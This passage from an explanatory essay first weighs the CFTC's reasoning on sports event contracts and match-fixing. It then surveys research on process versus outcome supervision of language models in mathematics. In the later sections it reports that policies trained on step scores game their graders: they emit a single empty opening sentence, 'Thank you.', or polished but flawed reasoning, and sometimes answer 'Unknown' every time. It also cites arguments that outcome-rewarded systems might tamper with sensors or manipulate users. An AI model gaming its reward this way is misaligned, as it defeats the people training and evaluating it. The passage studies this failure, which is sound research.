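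Inside information is a different problem because a person can profit from it without corrupting the game. A coach who tells a friend what the next play will be can still call the play he thinks is best. The friend then knows how a contract on that play will settle. Information about a whole game usually gives a smaller advantage, since learning that a star player is ill only improves a guess about the result. CFTC rules prohibit trading on misappropriated confidential information, but a tip shared seconds before a play leaves little time to notice anything odd.

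The argument about information is weaker. The CFTC says that traders have little insight into specific acts by identifiable players, so the prices of such contracts give the public almost no information. But traders can have some insight into a pitch. Teams write scouting reports to anticipate pitches, and most of the 18 pitches in the Clase trial matched one. The CFTC also says that contracts that seem uninformative alone may be informative in combination. Prices on many single pitches could presumably help forecast a pitcher's strikeouts.

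This argument is stronger when it is based on who has the information. A pitcher and catcher know what the next pitch is meant to be, but they can't lawfully trade on it, so the price can reflect what they know only if one of them breaks the rules or leaks it. The CFTC makes this point about referees and military personnel, and it applies equally to pitchers. The low value of the prices therefore results largely from the inside-information problem and adds little as a separate reason.

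The CFTC also worries that contracts on single plays could influence athletes' decisions during a game. In its reasons for disfavouring them, it doesn't mention how much money a person can stake on one. Leaving this out makes the case for a strict rule look stronger, because a thin market would limit what a fixer could win.

### Why one player's season total is acceptable

A player can also lower his own season statistics without anyone else's help. The CFTC replies that no single act decides an aggregate statistic, and that a player who tries to manipulate one will leave a detectable pattern in his performance.

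The first part of this reply works well for a season. Suppose a basketball player averages 10 points a game over 70 games, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and his scores are independent from game to game. A contract on whether he will score more than 700 points starts at about even odds. If he deliberately misses one game, the chance that he falls short rises only from 50% to about 58%. He would have to miss about eight games to raise it to 95%. He would then lose playing time and perhaps his place on the team, so L, the loss from performing worse, is much higher than for one bad pitch.

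But the protection weakens late in the season. If the same player has 695 points with one game left, he needs six more and has about a 77% chance of getting them. A contract that pays $1 if he falls short should then cost about 23 cents, and he could make it pay by sitting out the game. People can trade a season contract until it settles, so a fixer can wait until one game decides it, much as a tamperer in Paris could wait until evening.

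The CFTC's reasoning is least convincing for statistics from a single game, which it also treats as permitted. Porter's early exits were close to single acts, and the betting was clearer evidence against him than his performance. The proposal also relies on exchanges to monitor trading, an argument that fits Porter's case better.

A rule that separated high totals from low ones would match the risk more closely, because a player can guarantee only a low total. But an exchange can't let people bet on a high total unless somebody else bets on a low one. It could set the threshold so low that the player would fall below it only if he left the game early, but traders could then see that the contract was mostly a bet on an early exit.

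The CFTC expects that in tennis and golf, an individual's attempt to skew events will be detectable from the context and the player's record. But a favourite who loses on purpose may just seem to be having a bad day, and tennis and football account for most of the suspicious betting that regulated bookmakers report.

### How much depends on the exchanges

Critics can fairly object that the rule relies heavily on exchanges, which want people to trade, to check their own contracts, watch for suspicious trades and keep insiders out. Reporting suspicious trading to the league or consulting it about new contracts counts in a contract's favour, but the proposal does not strictly require either. No single factor decides a case, so an exchange could argue that its contract on a single play is an exception.

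The word "solely" may also leave a gap. A contract that pays only if a pitch is a ball and the pitcher's team wins does not settle solely on the pitch, so the CFTC's category for discrete actions doesn't clearly cover it. The CFTC could still find such a contract contrary to the public interest. Combination contracts like this are the exchanges' equivalent of parlays, which the gamblers in the Cleveland case used. Gayed reports that trading in combination contracts reached $545 million in December 2025.

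In the CFTC's defence, a flexible test is harder to design around than a fixed list, and it can also count against exchanges. The CFTC says the favoured categories are not a safe harbour, so it could reject a contract on a game's result if the exchange had poor surveillance. Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer* quotes the CFTC as expecting clearer rules to bring "shorter review cycles, fewer scope-related disputes", but faster approval mainly benefits exchanges. Whether the flexibility protects sport will depend on how often the CFTC blocks a contract, and there will be no record of that until the rule takes effect.

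### Would a ban move the betting elsewhere?

A ban may send traders to foreign or unlicensed markets, where American regulators see less. Investigators there could lack verified customer identities, as in the Paris case. The CFTC counts likely migration to these markets as a reason not to prohibit a contract.

But the risk that bettors will move to unlicensed markets is a weaker objection to banning narrow contracts than to banning contracts on results. Few people seem to want to stake much on single events, so there may be little trading to displace. An unlicensed market also needs someone to take the other side of each bet, and the illegal Indian bookmaker Hawkins visited did not offer bets on no-balls. American gamblers who still want to bet on a pitch can use a licensed sportsbook, within the $200 cap. The Australian yellow-card case is a reason not to rely too much on the lack of a market,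 since gamblers abroad found one where they could bet enough to make fixing worthwhile.

The CFTC gives the migration factor particular weight where demand for a contract is strong. But strong demand usually means a deep market, where a fixer can win more, so popularity makes a contract both more tempting to corrupt and harder to ban.

### The money on results

Even if exchanges stopped listing contracts on single plays, most of the money in sports betting would probably still be on results, margins and totals, which are the markets that football fixers prefer. The CFTC explicitly favours contracts on points differences, including in college sport, although point-shaving would corrupt them. It also permits contracts on results that officiating has affected, so a contract on the result of a match refereed by Robert Hoyzer would have been in the category it favours.

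The CFTC answers that a result usually depends on many people and that the odds on it are useful to businesses. For example, hotels could use the odds on a team's next games to set prices, and restaurants could use them to plan staffing. These uses are plausible, but in its proposal the CFTC mostly says that businesses could benefit in this way and gives less evidence that they do. Results do depend on many people in most team sports, but that only makes them more expensive to fix, and a large enough market can repay the cost.

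A limit on stakes would address this more directly, because it would reduce G, the fixer's winnings, for both results and single plays. But a low limit on result contracts would also discourage the well-informed traders who make prices accurate, and the CFTC defends these contracts because their prices carry information. The baseball cap does not have this drawback, since nobody needs an accurate price for the next pitch.

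## Grading each step or only the answer in mathematics

The CFTC prefers contracts on whole games because one person can often decide a single play. In AI training, many safety researchers instead prefer to score the steps, because scoring only the result can reward bad work.

Suppose a customer buys four notebooks at $3 each and pays with a $20 note. The change is $8, but a model works it out like this:

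4 × 3 = 14

20 − 14 = 8

Both lines are wrong, but the second error cancels the first. Outcome supervision gives this solution full marks, and the next update makes both errors more likely. Outcome supervision can also penalize correct steps. If the model writes 4 × 3 = 12 and then 20 − 12 = 7, the solution gets no marks, and the update makes the correct multiplication less likely along with the wrong subtraction. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result. Scoring each step avoids most of this problem, but the trainer needs a source for those scores.

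### The safety argument

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), by Stuhlmüller and Byun, makes a broader case for supervising steps. People can trust work before seeing its result if they understand each part of it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold.

Rewarding results, by contrast, encourages any method that produces them. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that a capable enough system will eventually compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is the easiest way to get a high score. Someone in Paris seems to have tampered with a thermometer for the same reason.

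In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) apply the argument to an AI assistant. An assistant rewarded for overall user satisfaction may learn to steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If a person instead rates each action on its own merits, the assistant might still influence users, but training wouldn't encourage it to, because a later change in their preferences wouldn't raise the score of the action that caused it.

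According to *Thoughts on process based supervision*, Holden Karnofsky later wrote about the same idea and cited Stuhlmüller and Byun, but said he got it mainly from Paul Christiano. A more recent name for it is "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", or MONA. The system learns to seek approval for its current step only, while the person giving approval thinks about the consequences.

Supervising steps is also more practical when the outcome is far off. People can judge the reasoning behind a 30-year forecast now, instead of waiting 30 years to score it.

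The argument depends on people understanding the steps. A developer can score a computer chip's layout by measuring its size and power consumption, but judging each design decision takes an expert. Decisions that each look harmless can also have a large effect together. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training on results can almost always do better on any single metric, and that structured systems for vision and language lost out to systems trained that way.

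Step scoring also creates an incentive to impress whoever judges the steps. It is therefore safer than outcome scoring only if the judge of the steps is harder to game than the measure of the result.

Experiments in mathematics can show whether scoring steps produces better reasoning. They can't test whether a system would corrupt a measurement by heating a sensor or changing what a user wants, because writing a line of algebra does neither.

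### School word problems, 2022

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured answer errors separately from reasoning errors, in which the final answer was right but human raters found at least one wrong step.

In the most outcome-based method, the researchers gave the model five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They then trained it on the solutions with right answers and repeated the process for up to five rounds. In the main alternative, they trained the model to imitate solutions written by people. This supervises every step, although nobody grades the model's own steps.

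At test time, the model again wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The researchers chose one by majority vote, which takes the most common answer, or by using an outcome reward model (ORM) or a process reward model (PRM).

| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating people | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
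| Right answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitating people | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating people | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitating people, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitating people, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, the first two methods got about the same share of answers wrong. But the model trained on answers alone reached the right answer through faulty reasoning on about 15% of all problems, compared with 9% for the model that imitated people. In one solution, it correctly worked out that a man uses six face masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied six by two to get the right total for two days.

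The size of this gap is uncertain because raters often disagreed. If an error counts only when both raters marked it, the reasoning error rates for the first two rows fall to 7.9% and 4.8%. If one rater is enough, they rise to 31.7% and 18.0%. The model trained on answers has the higher error rate in both cases.

Outcome supervision needed much less human labelling. A final answer takes one to four tokens (words or parts of words) per question, while a written solution takes hundreds. The extra labelling added little for a developer who needs only right answers to problems like these.

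The distinction between grading steps and grading answers was less clear for the reward models. The ORM was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the answer labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally. This would explain why training on ORM scores, instead of directly on right answers, cut faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5% without anyone labelling a step.

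*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for a similar effect in models that write out their reasoning before judging a solution. If the outcome depends closely on whether the steps are right, a model that predicts the outcome well must have learned something about the steps. The effect weakens when the model can predict the outcome from a shortcut, or when the steps only loosely determine success.

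Steps and answers are coupled in mathematics because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Scoring only the answers therefore teaches a model a good deal about the steps too. Uesato and colleagues expect a weaker effect in other domains, where bad behaviour such as manipulating a user can lead to a better result.

### 800,000 step labels, 2023

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) tested the two kinds of reward model on harder problems from the MATH dataset. The OpenAI team collected 800,000 human step labels, about 80 times as many as the DeepMind researchers had used to train their PRM.

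A language model wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and a reward model picked one. The process reward model (PRM), which scored each solution by the probability that every step was correct, picked one with the right answer on 78.2% of problems. The outcome reward model (ORM) did so on 72.4%, and majority voting gave the right answer on 69.6%. The PRM's lead widened as the number of solutions grew.

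This comparison wasn't entirely fair to either model. The ORM learned from about ten times as many solutions, while the PRM's human labellers mostly saw solutions chosen to be informative, meaning that the current PRM scored them highly despite their wrong answers. In a smaller experiment, the researchers estimated that this selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

For a cleaner comparison, "Let's Verify Step by Step" used a large process reward model (PRM) in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions. One group of models got a label for each step, another got a single label from the large PRM for the whole solution, and a third got only a check of the final answer. Step labels worked best at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM beat the answer check, probably because the PRM could reject solutions that reached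 the right answer through wrong reasoning.

Step labels therefore seem to help both by catching errors that cancel out and by showing where a solution went wrong. The second benefit matters most on hard problems. If 95% of solutions to a problem are wrong, learning that one more is wrong gives less than 0.1 bits of information. If that solution has ten steps and the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of them, learning which step contains it gives about 3.3 bits.

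Uesato and colleagues had found little difference in final answers between the two methods. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to scale, because in their experiments a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. Problem difficulty may also have contributed.

The PRM kept its advantage on recent American school exams and mathematics competitions that the model could not have seen in training. Choosing among 100 solutions, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. On the calculus, chemistry and physics exams, the ORM did worse than majority voting.

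Lightman and colleagues conclude that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that developers gain performance by choosing the safer method. The experiments support the claim about performance, but the claim about safety rests on arguments like Stuhlmüller and Byun's, because the main results measure correct answers and not tampering. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* acknowledges that nobody knew how far the results would extend beyond mathematics.

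### What a step label measures

Human labellers usually look for the first mistake. Uesato and colleagues gave raters the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to find the first major mistake, which was either a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect.

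*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains why researchers often treat everything after the first error as wrong. Later steps build on the error, so it is unclear what it would mean for one to be correct. If a model working out the change from $20 writes 4 × 3 = 14 and then 20 − 14 = 6, the subtraction is right but $6 is the wrong change.

Not everyone follows this convention. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test for graders, also marks any step derived from a mistake as wrong, but under the rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025), a later step can earn the top mark by correcting the mistake. The same rubric gives the lowest mark to a step that would take extensive effort to check, even if it is true, so it measures ease of checking as well as correctness.

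Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) generated step labels automatically. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual method. A model continues the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. If six out of eight do, the score is 0.75.

This score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from a step, not whether the step itself is correct. A wrong step can score well if the model usually corrects the mistake later or if another error cancels it, and a correct step can score badly if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model. The scores are also noisy when there are few continuations. With eight, a step with a 50% chance of success will score 0.25 or lower about one time in seven.

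These labels come entirely from checking final answers, so the method is outcome supervision applied to each step. It also works only on problems with known answers.

A developer can instead ask a model to judge the steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains judges that mark each step correct or incorrect before giving a verdict on the whole solution. One version also writes out its reasons before each mark. These labels rate the correctness of each step, but they are only as accurate as the judge. A judge that makes the same errors as the model being trained will mark those errors correct.

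The graders that developers use also differ in these ways. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two families of open process reward models (PRMs). Skywork's models estimate the chance of success, while Qwen's model looks for the first error, so the same score from each would mean different things.

### Picking solutions and training a policy

Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions. They did not train the model that wrote the solutions to get higher scores from the reward models, which would have put far more optimization pressure on those scores.

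Suppose a certain kind of wrong solution gets a very high score from the grader, and the model writes one about once in every million attempts. A set of 1,860 solutions will include one only about 0.2% of the time, and the odds are the same for the next problem. But if the model is learning from the scores, each high score makes such solutions more common. If their frequency doubled with every round of training, in 20 rounds they would go from one in a million to nearly every solution.

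Selection can still exploit a common flaw. If the model wrote a solution that exploited the flaw once in a thousand attempts, about 84% of sets of 1,860 solutions would contain at least one. The PRM's lead kept growing up to that set size, which suggests that flaws this common weren't a serious problem for it.

Training on step scores can also work. In the DeepMind study, the model proposed 96 versions of each step, the PRM picked the best, and the model learned to imitate the resulting solutions. Wrong answers fell to 12.9%, from 14.1% when the PRM only helped choose solutions. But the training lasted at most five rounds, and the researchers kept the round with the fewest wrong answers. This outcome check let them discard any round in which training on step scores had made the model less accurate.

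*Math-Shepherd* used its automatic step scores to train Mistral-7B, a small language model, with reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Step scores can therefore be useful for training, but Tiwari and colleagues found that policies trained on them alone can learn to exploit them. The 78.2% that Lightman and colleagues reported is evidence that a PRM can pick good solutions, but much weaker evidence that it is a safe target for training.

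### Whether outcome data is harder to learn from

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) challenge the idea that step labels have a fundamental advantage. They prove that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, apart from a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps.

Their theorem starts with n solutions written by an existing policy. Each step has a true reward, but the trainer sees only the total for each solution. The trainer finds the step rewards whose totals best fit the data, then uses them to estimate how well a new policy would do. With high probability, the error in that estimate is at most about

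H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

- H is the number of steps.
- C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a particular step in a particular situation and how often the old policy did.
- |R| is the number of possible reward functions the trainer considers.
- δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

If the number of steps doubles and the other terms stay the same, the trainer needs up to eight times as many solutions for the same accuracy. After fitting the step rewards, the trainer can use them with any algorithm that learns from a fixed set of solutions with step scores.

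Surprisingly, C compares single steps rather than whole solutions. Suppose the new policy takes each of 20 steps twice as often as the old one, and the situation at each stage doesn't depend on earlier choices. C is then only 2, but the new policy writes that exact solution about a million times as often. Earlier analyses suggested that the amount of data needed could depend on the much larger number.

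Errors that cancel threaten this method, because the fitted reward could be too high for one step and too low for another and still give the right total. To address this, the proof relies on different solutions passing through the same situation. If those solutions begin and end in many different ways, errors that cancel in one combination of beginning and ending will show up in others. In the notebook problem, 4 × 3 = 14 will sometimes come before a correct subtraction, and the answer will then be wrong.

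The theorem requires several assumptions:

- The outcome is the sum of the step rewards.
- The true reward function is among those the trainer considers.
- The solutions are independent samples from one policy.
- The old policy took every step that the new one relies on often enough.
- The current situation contains everything from the past that affects what happens next.

Language models fit these conditions poorly. If the situation is all the text so far, then once two solutions differ, they never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, for a related result, that when each token counts as a step, step coverage essentially becomes coverage of whole solutions.

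Adding up step scores is also a problem, because a single invalid step makes a proof fail even if the other nine are valid. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) find that when the outcome is the sum of the step scores, learning from outcomes instead of individual steps requires more examples by a factor of H, the number of steps, in the worst case. For a 20-step task, that is roughly 20 times as many. When the outcome is a success only if every step succeeds, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to 2^H, which is about a million for 20 steps.

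In this worst case, the learner almost never succeeds. A policy that guesses between two options at each of 20 steps gets them all right about once in a million attempts. But a policy that is right 90% of the time at each step succeeds in about 12% of attempts, so it can learn plenty from outcome scores. This may be why outcome supervision works much better on a model that can already solve some of the problems.

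Jia and colleagues leave open what happens when the policy gathers new data as it learns, which is how most reinforcement learning works. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove that outcome scores can be enough in this setting too, under conditions on coverage and on the functions the learner uses. They also construct two-step problems in which the number of examples needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with the complexity of the reward function, while learning from step rewards remains manageable.

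These theorems don't contradict the OpenAI experiments. A polynomial factor can be very large in practice, and Lightman and colleagues compared reward models trained on the same number of solutions. The theorems also assume that the outcome is what the trainer wants, so they don't help a trainer who cares about sound reasoning but can check only the answer.

Jia and colleagues also warn against rewarding each step by the model's chance of success after it. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving a problem. Starting a familiar method would raise that chance to 90%, and the next step would leave it there. Starting a better method would lower it to 50%, because the model usually gets the next step wrong, but doing that step correctly would guarantee success. Over the two steps, the familiar method would earn a total reward of 1.8 (0.9 + 0.9), while the better method would earn only 1.5 (0.5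 + 1.0) even when done correctly.

| Method | Sum of the chances | Sum of the changes | Best possible chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 | 90% |
| Better | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 | 100% |

When each step is rewarded according to the current chance of success, the policy collects reward at every step it spends in a promising position, which favours the familiar method. Rewarding the change in that chance favours the better method, because the changes add up to the final chance minus the starting chance. Jia and colleagues prove that rewards based on such changes preserve the best policy, while rewards based on the chances can lead to a policy that falls short by at least a third of the maximum reward.

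### How well graders find mistakes

ProcessBench, a widely used test, asks a grader to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or say there is none. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes the test's main score, F1, as the harmonic mean of a grader's accuracy on flawed and correct solutions. A grader that approves everything therefore scores zero. In the paper's comparison, Qwen's process reward model, trained on a large number of step labels, did best overall. A grader trained on automatically guessed labels did very badly.

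*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that several process reward models generalised poorly to ProcessBench's harder problems. General-purpose models show a similar decline. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested two of them on 200 flawed solutions from each of three problem sets and measured how often they found the first wrong step.

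| Problems | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-Small-24B | Best guess from position alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 52.0% | 48.5% | 19.3% |
| MATH | 38.0% | 33.0% | 18.9% |
| OmniMATH | 33.0% | 32.0% | 22.5% |

Both models did better than guessing, but their advantage shrank on harder problems. Both are small, and the best current models are probably much better at this, but they also have harder work to check. *Hard2Verify* tests graders on leading models' answers to recent olympiad problems, many of which don't ask for a single checkable answer. An outcome check is least useful on such problems, so a trainer would have to rely more on the grader.

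Grading steps also seems difficult outside mathematics. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) tested graders on the actions of AI agents that operate a computer through its screen. The best grader had an F1 score of 40.1 out of 100 for identifying wrong actions. F1 combines the share of flagged actions that are wrong with the share of wrong actions that the grader flags. If the two shares were equal, the grader would miss about 60% of the wrong actions, and a policy in training could earn a reward for each of them.

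## Training models on step scores alone

The DeepMind researchers trained a policy on step scores but still used final answers to decide which round of training to keep. Tiwari and colleagues tested what happens when step scores alone guide the training.

The researchers trained a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The math problems came from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad. They used group relative policy optimization, in which the model writes several solutions to each problem and an update makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A process reward model supplied the only reward. The researchers tracked how many answers were right but did not use this in training.

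### Two graders, two failures

| | Skywork grader | Qwen grader |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
| What it estimates | The chance of success | Whether a step contains an error |
| Reward for a solution | Score of the last step | Lowest step score |
| Reward during training | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Reached 1.0 within 100 updates |
| Accuracy during training | Peaked at 3–4% | Fell to 0% |
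| What the policy learned to write | Elaborate but flawed reasoning | One sentence |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3–4% is about one problem. Neither policy learned to solve the exam, though anyone watching only the reward would have thought both were doing very well.

With the Qwen grader, the policy ended up answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and then stopping without attempting any mathematics.

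A sentence that makes no mathematical claims contains no mathematical errors, so a grader that looks for errors has no reason to mark it down. Attempting the problem is riskier. If the grader approves each line of a genuine attempt 90% of the time, a ten-line solution has only about a 35% chance of avoiding a bad mark, and one bad mark is enough to lower the reward.

The training method also makes this failure hard to escape. Once every response in a group scores 1.0, none is above average, so the scores no longer change the policy.

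A separate test suggests that the Qwen grader's scores depend little on whether a step helps answer the question. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the question and gave the grader only the solution, its scores fell by 0.07 on average. But a solution often repeats enough of the question for a grader to follow it, which weakens this evidence.

The opening sentence is like a no-ball in that it looks ordinary and earns its reward whatever the final result. But the Lord's bowlers otherwise kept playing cricket, while the policy stopped doing mathematics entirely. The policy is more like a bowler who gets a bonus for every day without a no-ball and collects it by refusing to bowl.

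### How much of the Skywork gain was style

The Skywork grader estimates how likely a solution is to succeed, so a policy can't score well by saying nothing and has to look as if it is making progress. A grader this small probably can't solve AIME problems itself, and may rely on features that often accompany good solutions, such as an orderly layout and confident transitions.

Tests on ordinary solutions support this explanation. When the researchers inserted an unfounded assumption into a solution, a larger Skywork grader lowered its score by only 0.15 on average, compared with 0.78 for the Qwen grader.

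To estimate how much the policy had gained from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to problems from the 2025 exam, which it had not trained on. They meant to leave the mathematics unchanged.

| Solutions | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |
| After training, original wording | 0.641 |

Training raised the average score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. The researchers attribute that 43% to style and the remaining 57% to content.

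Rewording alone probably doesn't explain the whole drop. On ordinary solutions, it lowered the larger Skywork grader's scores by only 0.02 on average. If the effect on the smaller grader is similar, subtracting it reduces the style share to about 38%. A better control would have been to reword the untrained policy's solutions and score them with the same grader.

The 43% figure is less certain. Flawed reasoning is hard to reword faithfully, and clearer wording may expose a mistake that the original hid, in which case part of the drop would come from content. Rewording can also keep some of the style, such as the number of steps or a habit of announcing each one, and the figure would then be too low.

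The 57% that survived includes anything that rewording left unchanged, such as an elaborate but useless calculation, so it does not measure better reasoning either. Accuracy on the training problems never rose above 4%, so very little of the gain can have come from reasoning that led to right answers.

The test also shows why it is risky to approve a grader after testing it only on ordinary solutions. Wording seemed to have almost no effect on the Skywork grader's scores until the researchers tested the grader on solutions from a policy trained on those scores. The policy had learned to write unusual text for which the wording mattered a lot, an example of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

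### The same failures in other experiments

Researchers had seen both kinds of failure before. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters exploited step scores by writing nonsense or adding unnecessary steps.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) found the empty-step failure with larger policies and easier problems. They trained their own grader on OpenAI's human step labels, and it located first errors slightly better than any other grader in their ProcessBench comparison. They then used its scores to train policies with up to 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 problems from the MATH dataset, basing the reward mainly on each solution's lowest-scoring step.

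At first, training on step scores alone raised one policy's average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 39.5% to 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% it reached when trained on answers alone. On one of the tests, training on step scores also took only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy.

After about 270 updates, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The policy had begun to answer problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the grader scores each step using only the text up to that point. A polite opening, which is harmless if the mathematics comes next, therefore gets the same score when no solution follows.

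The failure appeared in every experiment that used step scores alone. The 49.3% comes from the best saved version of the policy, which the researchers could identify only by checking answers. Training on step scores can therefore help for a while, but the scores don't show when to stop.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) reported a different failure with the Qwen grader in *VeriGate*. They used the same policy and grader as Tiwari and colleagues but trained on MATH problems and multiplied the step scores together. High-scoring wrong solutions tended to have more words and steps than low-scoring ones, and they overused certain stock words.

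This complicates the explanation that grading for errors leads a policy to produce empty output. The type of grader seems to affect which exploits are available, but training may settle on whichever one the policy happens to produce often enough. The difference could also come from the problems used or from how the researchers combined the step scores.

Agrawal and colleagues also used Math-Shepherd as a second grader for the solutions. On problems that had been especially hard for the policy, they compared training on step scores alone with a method that used step scores only when every sampled answer was wrong.

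| Training | Qwen score | Math-Shepherd score | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step scores alone | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| Step scores only when all answers were wrong | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

Training on step scores alone more than doubled the Qwen score relative to the other method, but the second grader scored those solutions very low. The policy had probably learned to write solutions that the Qwen grader in particular scored highly. A second grader can therefore reveal some hacking even when too few answers are correct for accuracy to be informative.

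### Long, plausible and wrong

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, looked for bad incentives without training a model. They used about 84,000 existing solutions to 5,750 questions in a range of subjects. Each line already had a label of 1 if good and −1 if poor. They scored each solution by adding up its labels and a reward for a right answer, then checked which solution to each question scored highest.

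If each good line earns one point and a right answer earns one more, a solution with seven good lines and the right answer earns eight points, while one with ten good lines and a wrong answer earns ten. A policy that maximises this total should produce the longer, wrong solution.

About 30% of the solutions with the top total for their question gave the wrong answer. These wrong solutions made up 3.2% of the dataset, while those with the top total and the right answer made up 7.4%.

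Forbes and colleagues also count the 44.8% of solutions that were right but didn't have the top total as failures to preserve the best policy. These are less worrying, because the higher-scoring solution may also have been right. A more serious limitation is that the analysis shows only which solutions the reward favours. A policy might not find the long, wrong solutions, or might find much worse ones that aren't in the dataset.

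*What Broke & Why* (2026) shows that including a reward for the answer isn't always enough. In a training run it describes, the model could earn rewards for good behaviour even when its answer was wrong. By update 1,302, total reward was still rising while accuracy was falling.

### Small policies and hard problems

AIME is a poor test of whether step scores can improve a small model's accuracy, because the model may fail it under any reward. When Agrawal and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter policy on answers alone, using MATH problems, it also scored 0% on AIME. The flat accuracy in the Skywork run is therefore weak evidence that step scores prevented learning. But the reward rose so far without more right answers that the run is still strong evidence that the score stopped tracking success.

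Their results on easier tests are more informative:

| Policy | Training problems | Test | Answers alone | Step scores alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | MATH | GSM8K | 71.1% | 31.2% |
| 1.5 billion | MATH | MATH-500 | 39.8% | 14.2% |
| 7 billion | MATH | GSM8K | 92.3% | 92.0% |
| 7 billion | MATH | MATH-500 | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| 1.5 billion | Hard MATH problems only | GSM8K | 49.4% | 64.5% |
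| 1.5 billion | Hard MATH problems only | MATH-500 | 20.0% | 36.4% |

Training the small policy on step scores alone gave less than half the accuracy of training it on answers. The larger policy was barely affected. This may be because it was more capable, or because the researchers trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Cheng and colleagues' policies of the same size did eventually fail.

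Step scores did better in the last two rows. The hard problems were those where every sampled answer was still wrong after a first round of training. A policy scored only on its answers has almost nothing to learn from on such problems, so even an unreliable grader of steps can be better. It is unclear why the same kind of step reward did so much less damage here than on the full set.

None of these experiments shows what would happen with a much larger policy and grader. A stronger policy can earn more of its reward by solving problems, but it can also make more convincing mistakes. A stronger grader would catch more of those mistakes.

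### When step scores teach nothing

Step scores can also fail without being hacked. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) trained three models with up to 3 billion parameters on puzzles that required a long chain of deductions. Half of the puzzles lacked a necessary fact, and the models were supposed to recognise that they couldn't answer those puzzles.

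The experiments split the reasoning into steps at sentences, line breaks or special markers. The step scores came from a language model judge, rules that checked intermediate values, and measures of the model's uncertainty. Some versions also included a reward for the final answer. None of these approaches gave the models a useful signal, and a scoring method that seemed plausible for one kind of puzzle didn't suit the other.

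Liu and colleagues give no accuracy figures for these attempts, so it is hard to tell how close any version came to working. Still, the attempts suggest that designing good step scores is difficult even when a program can check some of the steps.

Scoring only answers also failed on the algebra puzzles, where all three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time. This was right for every unanswerable puzzle and wrong for all the others. The Qwen policy's empty sentence was a similar response. Whether it is scored on steps or answers, a policy can learn to avoid the task if doing so earns a reliable reward and real attempts usually fail.

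### When a better grader helps

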